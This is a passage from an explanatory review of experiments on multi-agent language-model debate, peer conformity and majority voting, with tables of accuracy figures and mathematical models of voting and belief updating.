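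In these experiments, an answer is wrong if it doesn't match the reference. For a safety question, the reference can be an expected behavior, such as refusing a harmful request, and an AI model labeled some of the moral questions without independent human checks. Wrong unanimity also rose on knowledge and reasoning questions, from 6.7% to 9.5% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 22.9% for Llama.

Llama's small overall gain also combines two opposite changes. Debate raised the accuracy of its votes from 73.9% to 78.1% on safety questions but lowered it from 75.7% to 71.6% on knowledge and reasoning questions. A different mix of questions could have produced a clear overall gain or a clear loss.

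### Effective voters

If three agents always succeed and fail on the same questions, their vote is worth no more than one agent's answer. Batra and colleagues express this as a number of effective voters. Score each agent 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let σ² be the variance of those scores. The average of three independent scores has variance σ²/3. If the correlation between any two agents' scores is ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + 2ρ)/3. That equals the variance for n independent agents when:

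n = 3/(1 + 2ρ)

A team of N agents with correlation ρ counts as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents. Three agents count as three when ρ is 0, as 1.5 when it is 0.5, and as one when it is 1. The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a guide to how well a majority vote corrects errors.

Batra and colleagues calculated the number for questions on which the first answers weren't unanimous:

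| Model | No peers, 3 rounds | Debate, 3 rounds | No peers, 12 rounds | Debate, 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.34 | 1.18 | 2.10 | 1.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.80 | 1.15 | 1.70 | 1.07 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.25 | 1.33 | 1.77 | 1.02 |

After 12 rounds, the debaters' values of 1.02 to 1.07 correspond to correlations of 0.90 to 0.97, compared with values of 1.70 to 2.10 and correlations of 0.21 to 0.38 without peers. The debaters had lost most of their independence after three rounds.

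Choosing questions on which agents disagree makes the agents look more independent than they usually are. The gap between the no-peer condition and debate was smaller across all questions with a reference answer. After three rounds, three agents without peers were equivalent to only 1.27 to 1.62 independent voters, compared with 1.07 in debate for all three models.

Agents can have correlated results without communicating, because the same questions are hard for every copy of a model. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this with estimation problems, which ask for rough quantities. Across 15 open models, the errors of two answers sampled separately from the same model had a typical correlation of about 0.91 over the set of questions. Thirty such answers are equivalent to about 1.1 answers with uncorrelated errors.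 After the researchers subtracted the error shared by all of a model's answers to a question, the remaining errors were essentially uncorrelated. A low number of effective voters is therefore evidence of peer influence only if the number is higher for the same agents without peers.

The agents' loss of independence isn't evidence of harm either, because accuracy may rise enough to make up for it. Suppose three agents each get 60 of 100 questions right, and debate brings all three to the same 90 right answers. They now count as one voter, but accuracy has risen by 30 points. In the experiments by Batra and colleagues, accuracy after debate was about one point higher than in the first vote.

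The results of Bertalanič and Fortuna show how much the benefit of voting can shrink when agents no longer answer independently. The next table shows the average accuracy of individual agents and how many points the final vote adds to it.

| Test and model | Individual accuracy, no peers (%) | Added by the vote (points) | Individual accuracy, debate (%) | Added by the vote (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
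| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0 | 7.0 | 56.1 | 2.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 32.2 | 8.8 | 36.9 | 2.4 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 37.3 | 11.0 | 14.4 | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 62.2 | 4.5 | 59.9 | 0.8 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 42.4 | 5.3 | 43.8 | 1.2 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 63.5 | 1.8 | 59.0 | 3.0 |

In three of the six rows, individual debaters were more accurate than agents that revised alone, but after the vote, the agents that revised alone were more accurate. Voting raised accuracy more without peers in every row except the last. This fits the idea that peers pass on some correct answers but also spread errors that independent agents would have made on different questions.

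Longer debates are unlikely to restore the lost variety. In the 12-round runs by Batra and colleagues, 94–99% of the teams that had disagreed at first were unanimous by the end of a debate, compared with about 36% of teams without peers. On the questions that had caused initial disagreement, Qwen agents agreed on a wrong answer 40.0% of the time when they debated and 20.9% of the time without peers. The confidence intervals overlap because there were only about 45 teams. Over all 600 questions, which include many easy ones, the rates were 13.7% and 8.8%.

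### Larger models and numerical estimates

Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated their maths test with the larger Qwen2.5-32B on 100 problems. Debate scored 58.6%, unrelated reasoning 59.0% and the no-peer condition 63.0%. No team changed its answer in the third and final round of debate.

Debate had its best result in the paper with Qwen3-8B-think. On MMLU-Hard, debate scored 90%, the no-peer condition 87% and a vote on the first answers 86%. On GSM-Hard, debate scored 72.0%, below both the no-peer condition at 73.6% and the vote on first answers at 73.0%. Each test had 100 questions, so debate's lead over the no-peer condition on MMLU-Hard is three questions. That is a reason to test more reasoning models, but not enough to show that they benefit from peers.

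Peers can help in a different way on estimation problems. The final answer is an average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, and agents don't need to choose the exact right answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič compared debate with revising alone for 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, with any extended reasoning turned off. On 529 estimation questions, the typical error was 0.008 orders of magnitude (about 2%) larger with debate than with revising alone, a difference that could be chance. On 500 questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, it was 0.015 orders of magnitude (about 3.5%) larger with debate, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

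Debate narrowed the spread of estimates within teams of five by 78% on the first set and 84% on the second, but its total improvement over a single agent was only 2.4% and 5.5%. The estimates converged without getting much closer to the truth because the agents shared most of their error. Neither averaging nor discussion among the agents can remove an error they all make.

### When peers prevent harm

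The clearest evidence that peers help comes from Llama in the experiments by Batra and colleagues. Revising alone lowered Llama's accuracy, so it was much more accurate in debate than in the no-peer condition. The difference was inconclusive for Qwen and Gemma. Llama was also the least stable of the three models. In the 12-round runs, only 14% of Llama teams in the no-peer condition made no further changes after the first revision, compared with 70% in debate. Peers seem to have protected correct answers by keeping agents from repeatedly changing their minds.

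Llama-3.1-8B behaved differently in the experiments by Bertalanič and Fortuna, where the no-peer condition scored slightly higher than debate on both GSM-Hard and MMLU-Hard. Starting accuracy may explain much of the difference. In their experiments, a single answer was right 20% of the time on GSM-Hard and 46% on MMLU-Hard, while in the other experiments the vote on Llama's first answers was right 77% of the time. Revision in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments therefore had more wrong answers to correct and fewer right answers to spoil.

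Debate can therefore beat the no-peer condition because peers add something useful or because they limit the damage from revising. Comparing debate with the first vote helps to distinguish these explanations. Llama's accuracy after debate was clearly higher than in the no-peer condition but only half a point higher than in the first vote, so stopping after that vote would have been almost as accurate and used much less compute.

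In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) found that debate ended with more correct answers than private revision, a result that extends to reasoning models. They used teams of three copies of a model on MMLU-Pro, with three rounds of revision. The comparison comes from a follow-up designed after their main experiment, in which both conditions started from the same saved first answers, so differences in those answers can't explain the result. The follow-up included 11 runs with reasoning models, and in every run some correct majorities became wrong and some wrong majorities became correct.

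In their main experiment, which covered 6,925 debates with 14 models, the majority answer changed from wrong to right 804 times and from right to wrong 251 times. Debate's net gain over the first vote was 553 questions, or about eight percentage points, far more than the 0.5 to 1.2 points that Batra and colleagues found.

Part of that gain may come from how the initial votes were counted. When three agents gave three different answers, the scoring rule picked the first in alphabetical order, which is close to picking at random. Such ties decided about 10% of the initial and final votes combined in the part of the data that Li and colleagues checked. Debate resolves most of these ties, but a few more independent answers might also resolve them. The gain also varies by model. For GLM-4.6 with reasoning turned off, debate corrected five wrong majority answers but overturned six correct ones,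 so accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%.

Li et al. and Hao et al. got different results on the same benchmark, possibly because they used different numbers of rounds. GPT-4o revised only once, and the revision helped. Agents that revise alone three times have more chances to abandon a right answer, while debaters tend to settle early. The results may also differ because the GPT-4o agents saw their earlier answer without the reasoning behind it. Running the same models for one, two and three rounds, with and without peers, would show which explanation is right.

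## Experiments that change what peers say and who says it

In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons people go along with a group. Under normative influence, a person agrees to win approval or avoid conflict. Under informational influence, a person agrees because they treat the group's view as evidence about the right answer. For example, someone may follow a crowd out of a station to fit in, or because they assume the crowd knows where the exit is.

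Both motives produce the same behavior, so a switch to a peer's answer could come from either. It isn't clear that a language model can have the first, because it has no standing in the group to protect, although its training may have rewarded agreement. To find out why a model switches, researchers write the peers' messages themselves and vary the number of peers, their arguments or their labels.

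Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, 2026) tested social pressure on questions with no right answer, such as which fruit to display in a room. Each model was assigned a preference and told that the other participants preferred the alternative. Four of the six models switched more often when the prompt described a named ballot instead of a secret one, and five did so when the prompt said the vote would count in their performance review. Five also switched more often when the peers had seen the room, which gave the models a reason to trust them.

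Models therefore respond to descriptions of social pressure, but they may only be reproducing how people behave in such scenes. The 120 repetitions of each condition add little certainty, because most of the models ran at or near a temperature of zero and would give almost the same reply each time. Bito and colleagues also found that the named ballot and the better-informed peers shifted internal activity in different directions in the early layers of Llama-3.1-70B, and they suggest that the two kinds of conformity have different mechanisms. However, any two sentences with different meanings could shift activity in different directions.

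*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tests why models follow their peers by comparing the models' responses with calculated probabilities. Nine models each received one clue of their own and recommendations from one to three advisers, all with a stated reliability. In a medical task, each piece of evidence was right two-thirds of the time, so one piece makes a diagnosis 67% likely, two that agree make it 80% likely and three make it 89% likely. The models' confidence rose with the evidence, as it should if they use peers as information. In a legal task, where each piece of evidence was right only 55% of the time, the models gave advisers a weight above 1.55 and their own clue a weight of 0.81, when the correct weight for both was 1.

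The paper describes this extra weight on advisers as "normative-like". But only the legal task used such weak evidence, so the task's subject or wording could explain the extra weight. Small errors also look large when evidence is this weak, since treating a 55% reliable adviser as 60% reliable doubles the adviser's weight. The models' stated confidence in the legal task was only one to three points too high on average.

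Asking models about their motives doesn't settle the matter either. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) questioned two models about cases in which they had followed a group. Llama3-70B admitted the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B did so in 7 of 260. The models may differ more in how they explain their answers than in why they gave them. Whether peers move models toward right or wrong answers matters more for debate, and experiments can measure this without establishing the motive.

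### How many peers agree

Hao and colleagues built groups of four peers around GPT-4o, using the correct answers to control how many peers were right. Each kind of group had 250 cases. The last column shows the score of an agent that always copies the majority and breaks ties at random.

| Peers with the right answer | GPT-4o's accuracy (%) | Copying the majority (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6 | 0 |
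| 1 of 4 | 14.0 | 0 |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2 | 50 |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2 | 100 |

GPT-4o came close to copying the majority. It had some ability to recognize a right answer, because it beat the copying rule when only one or two peers were right. But one right peer against three wrong ones raised accuracy by 8.4 points, while a second right peer added 47.2. In ordinary debates, agents with a wrong answer seldom face a majority of right peers, so these debates rarely produce the large gains at the bottom of the table.

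*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared how readily peers mislead a model that is right with how readily they correct one that is wrong, using 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Four small open models answered alone, read answers without reasons from six simulated peers, and answered again. The table shows how the models responded when all six peers agreed.

| Model | Right answers lost when all peers were wrong (%) | Wrong answers repaired when all peers were right (%) |
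|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5 | 98.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6 | 59.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3 | 39.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4 | 5.0 |
| All four | 62.9 | 51.5 |

The claim in the paper's title depends on a comparison with mixed groups of peers. Harmful revisions rose from 15.6% with mixed peers to 62.9% with unanimously wrong ones, an increase of 47 points. Helpful revisions rose from 32.7% with mixed peers to 51.5% with unanimously right ones, an increase of 19 points. But the mixed groups already favored the right answer, because three peers gave it and the other three each gave a different wrong answer. Three peers must change their answers to make such a group unanimously right, compared with at least five to make it unanimously wrong. If only the unanimous groups are compared, the gap between harmful and helpful revisions shrinks from 28 points to 11.

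Qu and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may account for some of the remaining gap, because models can only repair answers they first got wrong, and those questions may be harder. On those questions alone, which allow a fairer comparison, the models switched to a unanimous group's answer about equally often whether the group was right (51.5%) or wrong (56.8%).

Weng and colleagues found that groups corrected models more often than they misled them. Their benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice questions, mostly on reasoning. In its two simplest conditions, six other agents answer before the tested model does, and either all give the right answer or all give a wrong one. Qwen2-72B corrected 56.1% of the answers it had got wrong alone when the other agents were right, and switched to a wrong answer on 28.9% of those it had got right when they were wrong. For Llama3.1-405B, the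 figures were 29.0% and 10.0%. Of the seven models with detailed results, only Llama3.1-8B lost a larger share of its right answers (35.3%) than it corrected of its wrong ones (32.3%).

Several differences could explain the conflict. BenchForm includes much larger models, and its models see the group's answers before answering, so they have no earlier answer to keep or change. Small Qwen models followed the group almost every time in both experiments, whether the group was right or wrong.

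Some revisions in these experiments don't depend on what peers answer. In the experiments by Qu and colleagues, models still changed 25.3% of their answers when all six simulated peers said they were unsure, and 34.9% when the six split evenly between right and wrong answers.

### What the message contains

Hao and colleagues tested the effect of a message's content by having a single peer give the same wrong answer in four ways: with no other text, with a claim that it was correct, with generic text that solved nothing, and with a plausible but faulty argument about the question. The table shows how often three models adopted the wrong answer, with 500 cases per cell.

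| Peer's message | GPT-4o (%) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (%) | Qwen3-Plus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| Plus a claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| Plus generic text | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| Plus a plausible faulty argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

A specific faulty argument was the most persuasive message for all three models, 9 to 25 points ahead of generic text. The other messages had less consistent effects. A bare claim of correctness moved Qwen3-Plus by 14 points but barely affected GPT-4o. Generic text made GPT-4o more likely to accept the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely, perhaps because DeepSeek treated an empty explanation as evidence against the answer.

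The percentages overstate how easily peers mislead these models in ordinary debates. The cases come from 100 questions on which GPT-4o had appeared likely to abandon a right answer after reading peers' reasoning. The prompt also told each model that it had previously given the right answer, which was true of the original GPT-4o agent in only 253 of the 500 cases. Messages that added generic text to the claim of correctness were about 130 tokens longer than the claim alone, and the faulty arguments were about 100 tokens longer still, so some of the arguments' effect could come from length or style.

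Because every message in that test backed a wrong answer, it can't show whether sound arguments persuade more than faulty ones. The ordinary GPT-4o debates that Hao and colleagues ran offer some evidence. The table compares the adjusted switching rates already given for agents that read peers' reasoning with the same rates for agents that saw only the answers:

| What agents saw | Wrong to right (%) | Right to wrong (%) |
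|---|---|---|
| Peers' answers | 33.1 | 24.4 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 40.4 | 32.1 |

The first column includes only agents with at least one peer that had the right answer. Adding reasoning raised the rates of both helpful and harmful switches by seven to eight points. It made peers more persuasive without making agents noticeably better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Of the 487 agents that changed their answers only after they saw reasoning, 146 corrected an error, 166 abandoned a right answer and 175 swapped one wrong answer for another.

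Batra and colleagues measured the effects of peers' answers and reasoning more finely, using the probabilities that a model assigns to each option before it replies. They report the change in logits, or log-odds units. If an agent first answered A and a peer answered B, a shift of one logit toward B multiplies the odds of B over A by about 2.7. On Qwen3.5-9B, the peers' answers alone produced a shift of 0.59 logits, and their reasoning with the final answer line removed produced 1.31. For an agent that assigns A and B equal probability, these shifts would raise the probability of B from 50% to 64% and 79%, respectively.

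Reasoning accounted for 69% of the sum of the two effects on Qwen and 60% on Gemma-4-E4B. However, a worked solution often makes its answer obvious even with the last line removed, so some of the influence credited to reasoning may come from the implied answer. The measure also doesn't distinguish between a pull toward a wrong answer and a pull toward a right one.

### Who the message comes from

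A debate prompt usually labels one reply as the agent's own and the others as its peers'. Batra and colleagues tested these labels by swapping the two texts, so that a peer's reply appeared as the agent's previous opinion and the agent's reply appeared as a peer's. Labeling a text as the agent's own raised its score by 0.75 logits on Qwen, 1.09 on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.30 on Gemma. Moving the labeled text to another place in the prompt changed the result by 0.03 logits or less. Agents therefore give extra weight to text labeled as their own, which can make them keep an answer whether it is right or wrong.

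In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found that labels push agents the other way, toward their peers. In their debates, each agent read the reply of one other copy of the same model. An anonymous version of the prompt listed both replies in random order, without identifying the agent's own. Since copies of a model are equally reliable on average, an agent that ignored labels should follow its peer about as often as it keeps its own answer. The table shows what agents did when they disagreed on medical exam questions. The rows don't add up to 100% because agents sometimes chose a third answer.

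| Model | Labeled: followed peer (%) | Labeled: kept own (%) | Anonymous: followed peer (%) | Anonymous: kept own (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.0 | 19.2 | 51.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.9 | 27.4 | 49.8 | 47.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.8 | 38.2 | 50.9 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 54.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.4 | 48.6 | 40.8 | 47.5 |

Labels shifted agents toward the peer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. Timing may explain the conflict with the label-swapping results. Batra and colleagues measured the model's preference before it wrote any reasoning, while Choi and colleagues counted answers given afterward. Besides the labels, the ordinary and anonymous prompts differ in their instructions. The ordinary prompt asks the agent to update its response in view of "other agents' opinions", while the anonymous one includes the agent's own reply among the opinions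 to consider. Some of the apparent deference may therefore be obedience to the instruction to update.

Anonymity reduced harmful influence more than helpful influence in most cases. With Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, wrong peers led agents to abandon right answers 64.3% less often, while right peers corrected wrong answers 14.9% less often. This should normally make individual agents more accurate, but overall accuracy stayed about the same. Disagreements may have been too rare to affect the total, or the individual gains may not have changed the result of the vote. Choi and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect a consistent gain, because hiding names gives the agents no new evidence about the question.

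#### Track records and titles

Other experiments give the model a description of the peer. Batra and colleagues introduced a peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table shows how far each change moved the model toward the peer's answer.

| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B (logits) | Llama-3.1-8B (logits) | Gemma-4-E4B (logits) |
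|---|---|---|---|
| From ordinary person to professor | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| From poor to strong track record | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.91 |

A peer's track record influenced all three models more than its status did. A peer described as a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. Favoring track record over status is sensible if the descriptions are true, but the models could not check them, so a false record would presumably have just as much influence.

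Qu and colleagues tested workplace titles such as "team leader". Giving one peer in a mixed group a title raised harmful revisions from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered helpful ones from 32.7% to 30.4%. In a further test, they increased the number of peers with titles from one to five. Revisions toward the titled peers' answer rose by about 30 points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. Much of that rise may be due to the number of peers who agreed rather than their authority. The peers without titles always gave the opposing answer, so each added title also moved one more peer to the titled peers' side, and five peers against one would be persuasive without any titles.

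BenchForm lets models observe a track record instead of reading a description of one. In the trust condition, the group answers several earlier questions correctly and then gets the current one wrong. In the doubt condition, it gets the earlier questions wrong and the current one right. Nobody tells the model which earlier answers were correct. The table covers the questions each model answered correctly alone and shows the share it then got wrong.

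| Model | Wrong peers, no history (%) | Trust: wrong peers, good history (%) | Doubt: right peers, bad history (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |

Wrong peers were usually more persuasive when they had a good history. On average, though, the models made the most errors in the doubt condition, where the whole group gave the right answer. Weng and colleagues include these errors in their "conformity rate", but a model that rejects the group's answer isn't conforming to it. Distrusting a group with a poor record is reasonable, but it shouldn't lead a model to reject an answer it finds by itself. The models may instead have been continuing a pattern. In the example of the doubt condition, the tested agent disagrees with everyone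 else in the earlier discussions, and disagreeing again would now produce an error.

### Answers settled before any reasoning

Batra and colleagues tested when a debating agent settles on an answer. They took replies in which an agent had changed its answer, removed the reasoning, and made the model choose an option immediately. They then checked whether this forced answer matched the one the agent had given after reasoning.

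| Model | Changes already settled, debate (%) | Changes already settled, no peers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4 | 22.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4 | 35.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5 | 12.6 |

On Qwen, about two-thirds of the answer changes in debate were predictable before the agent wrote anything. The reasoning that followed often supported a choice the model already favored, so a debate transcript can mislead readers about why an agent changed its answer. On questions with changes in both debate and the other condition, the gap between the two was still 41 points for Qwen, 36 for Gemma and 16 for Llama, so it isn't due to some questions producing more changes in debate.

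An early choice could reflect deference to the peers or, equally, quick use of good evidence. A person who reads a correct proof can state its conclusion without rewriting the proof, and debaters have just read their peers' worked solutions. An agent revising alone has no new solution to read, so more of its changes naturally emerge while it writes. Changes made without peers also depend more on chance, and a forced early answer can't predict a change that depends on random choices later in the reply.

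The percentages combine changes toward right and wrong answers, so they aren't evidence for either explanation over the other. A better test would give agents sound and faulty arguments for the same answer. Sound arguments should produce more early changes than faulty ones if the early choice reflects good use of evidence, whereas the quality of the argument should make little difference if the choice reflects deference.

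A model's early preference isn't always final. When Batra and colleagues replaced Qwen's own reasoning with neutral filler, the gap between debate and the no-peer condition stayed about the same. But when they inserted reasoning that Qwen had written for a different question, the gap fell from 43.0 points to 4.6. What a model writes before it answers can therefore change a choice it seems to have already made, so writing out its reasoning could also give it a chance to reject a bad argument.

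### Resisting wrong peers without ignoring right ones

Some prompts make models harder to mislead, but they also tend to make them harder to correct. Qu and colleagues asked models to think step by step, which cut harmful revisions from 63.9% to 36.5% when all peers were wrong. It also made the models less likely to accept a correction, apparently because their earlier argument for the wrong answer was still in their context. Asking models to reconsider after they had responded to the peers often just returned them to their first answer. This cut harmful revisions to 41.2%, but it also cut helpful revisions from 52.7% to 33.4% when all peers were right.

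A similar request had opposite effects on two models in BenchForm. When Weng and colleagues asked Llama3-70B to double-check its answer, its error rate in the trust condition fell from 44.4% to 22.8%. The same request raised Qwen2-72B's error rate from 30.5% to 45.0%, because the model tended to switch from its own answer to the majority's when it rechecked.

Hao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict which agents would adopt a peer's answer, then gave the 20% at highest risk a prompt that encouraged independence. In that group, harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. The same kind of prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points when they gave it only to high-risk agents whose first answers were right. But selecting those agents requires knowing the correct answers in advance, which would make debate unnecessary.

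## What mathematical models of voting and debate predict

The oldest mathematical argument for voting is the jury theorem, which the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it applies to a majority vote between two options and assumes that voters are competent and independent. Competence means every voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing the right option. Independence means one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If both hold, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (with an odd number of voters, to avoid ties), and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

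Three voters reach the right decision if all three are right or if exactly two are:

accuracy of the vote = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three voters are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, the probability that all three are right is 0.216 and the probability that exactly two are right is 0.432, so a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. With five such voters, the vote is right 68.3% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than one voter alone.

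### How shared errors weaken a vote

Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard yes-or-no questions, and a model gets 90% of its answers right on the easy ones and 30% on the hard ones. A single answer is right 60% of the time overall, as before. A vote over three answers is right on 97.2% of the easy questions but only 21.6% of the hard ones, for an average of 59.4%, so voting now lowers accuracy slightly. With a very large team, the vote would get every easy question right and every hard one wrong, and would score 50%.

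The answers in this example are independent on any one question but not over the whole test, because a mistake by one agent suggests that the question is hard and that the others will get it wrong too. The agents are competent on average over the test, but not on every question. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that competence and independence are in fundamental tension. This tension is why repeated answers from one model can count as so few effective voters.

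With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi and colleagues prove a version of the jury theorem for this case. Let K be the number of options, N the number of agents, and Δ the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the most likely wrong one. If the right answer is the most likely one and N exceeds K/Δ², then:

probability that the vote is right ≥ 1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²)

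The bound explains why a large vote finds a model's most likely answer, but it is almost uninformative for the small teams used in practice. With five agents and four options, it applies only if Δ is above 0.89. A second bound covers teams of any size whose members are right more than half the time. If five agents are each right 60% of the time, their vote is right 68.3% of the time, but this bound guarantees only 9.5%.

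### Beliefs as counts

To model debate, Choi and colleagues describe each agent's belief as a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. An agent with counts (3, 2) leans toward the first answer, and one with counts (30, 20) leans the same way but more firmly. To answer, the agent takes two steps:

1. Draw a set of probabilities, one per answer, from a Dirichlet distribution with these counts. This is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. Its average is proportional to the counts, and larger counts keep the draws closer to that average.
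2. Draw an answer using those probabilities.

The two steps together make each answer's probability equal to its share of the total count. An agent with counts (3, 2) therefore gives the first answer 60% of the time.

Each agent keeps a count for each possible answer. In each round of debate, it looks at its own latest answer and those of the other agents it can see, and adds one to an answer's count each time that answer appears. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn, in which someone draws balls from an urn with replacement, then adds a new ball of the same color for each one drawn.

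Let S be an agent's total count and p its belief in the right answer, so its count for that answer is Sp. If it sees n answers from agents with the same belief, it expects np of them to be right. Its expected belief after the round is:

(Sp + np)/(S + n) = p

The expected belief after an update is the same as the belief before it, so the belief is a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its current value. The derivation doesn't require independent answers, because the expected number of right answers is the sum of each answer's probability of being right, even when the answers are correlated.

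Suppose three agents each have counts (3, 2), where the first answer is right, so each has a belief of 0.6 in the right answer. Three observed answers add an expected 1.8 to the count for the right answer, so the expected new belief is (3 + 1.8)/8 = 0.6. The table shows the possible outcomes and the accuracy of a new three-agent vote after each.

| Right answers seen | Probability (%) | New counts | New belief | Accuracy of a new vote (%) |
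|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | (3, 5) | 0.375 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 28.8 | (4, 4) | 0.500 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 43.2 | (5, 3) | 0.625 | 68.4 |
| 3 | 21.6 | (6, 2) | 0.750 | 84.4 |

### Why the first vote does the work

In this example, a single agent is right 60% of the time, and a vote on the first answers is right 64.8% of the time. Averaging the last column of the table gives 64.2% for a vote after one round of debate, and a second round lowers this to 63.9%. All of the team's advantage over a single agent comes from voting, and debate slightly reduces that advantage. Debate moves some teams toward the right answer and others away from it, and the losses slightly outweigh the gains.

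Choi and colleagues' theorem concerns the beliefs of individual agents, so it doesn't rule out a better vote after debate, although they conclude that majority voting accounts for essentially all of debate's gains. If the agents start with counts (2, 3), so that the right answer is the less likely one, one round of debate raises the accuracy of the vote from 35.2% to 35.8%. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore overstate the theorem in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* when they describe it as proof that debate can't beat a majority vote in expectation.

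Debate can make individual agents more accurate without improving their majority vote. If each of the three agents copied the majority answer, individual accuracy would rise from 60% to 64.8% in one round, but the accuracy of the majority vote would stay at 64.8%.

### What the counting model leaves out

In the model, agents count answers and ignore the arguments for them. A correct proof counts the same as a guess, so an agent cannot recognize when a peer's solution is better than its own. If agents could do this even some of the time, correct answers would have more influence than wrong ones, and the expected belief in the correct answer would rise.

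Each agent counts its peers' answers and uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of how often copies of itself give each answer, but its task is to find the true answer. An agent that knew its peers were usually right could treat their agreement as evidence of the truth and become more accurate.

The theorem also covers an agent that sees only its own previous answers, a case Choi and colleagues compare to repeated self-refinement. The model therefore predicts that self-correction has no effect on average. Trials contradict this prediction, with self-correction greatly improving Mistral Large's results on satisfiability problems and greatly worsening GPT-3.5's on CommonSenseQA.

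#### Which networks the result covers

The individual-level result requires that an agent's belief equal the average belief of the agents it sees, itself included. Choi and colleagues show that this holds in three cases:

- identical agents that all see one another
- agents that see no one else
- separate groups of identical agents, in which everyone sees everyone in the same group

An agent's expected belief in the right answer can fail to stay constant when agents see only their neighbors in a line or a ring. Suppose three agents in a line each start with counts of (1, 1) for right and wrong answers, and only the first answers correctly. Including its own answer, the first agent sees one right and one wrong, so its belief stays at 0.5. The middle agent sees all three answers and falls to 0.4, and the last sees two wrong answers and falls to 0.25. The middle agent's expected belief falls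 again in the next round because the average belief of the three agents, 0.383, is below its own.

This failure has a limited effect. If the agents start with identical counts, each agent's expected belief, meaning its average over all the ways a debate could go, still stays constant in any fixed network. This is because each new expected belief is a weighted average of earlier ones, which were all equal at the start. The network's structure changes how beliefs spread but can't create an overall gain.

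In this model, a team whose agents start with different beliefs gains from debate when its better members hold their beliefs more firmly, meaning they have higher total counts. Suppose one agent has a belief of 0.9 in the correct answer and another 0.5, and both see both answers. If both have a total count of 10, the first is expected to fall to 0.867 and the second to rise to 0.533, so the average stays at 0.7. If the first agent has a total of 20 and the second a total of two, the expected average rises to 0.741. If the totals are swapped, it falls to 0.659.

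### Comparing the prediction with accuracy over five rounds

Choi and colleagues check the martingale prediction by averaging the accuracy of five agents after each round, without taking a vote. They describe the results as essentially flat. The table gives their figures for Qwen2.5-7B and the average accuracy of separate single-agent runs.

| Test | Single-agent runs (%) | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 5 (%) |
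|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 54.0 | 48.8 | 49.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 77.4 | 72.7 | 72.9 |
| MMLU, medicine | 78.7 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| MMLU, formal logic | 49.1 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 40.5 |
| HellaSwag | 78.8 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 78.7 |
| CommonSenseQA | 81.5 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 83.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7 | 46.1 | 46.0 | 45.6 |

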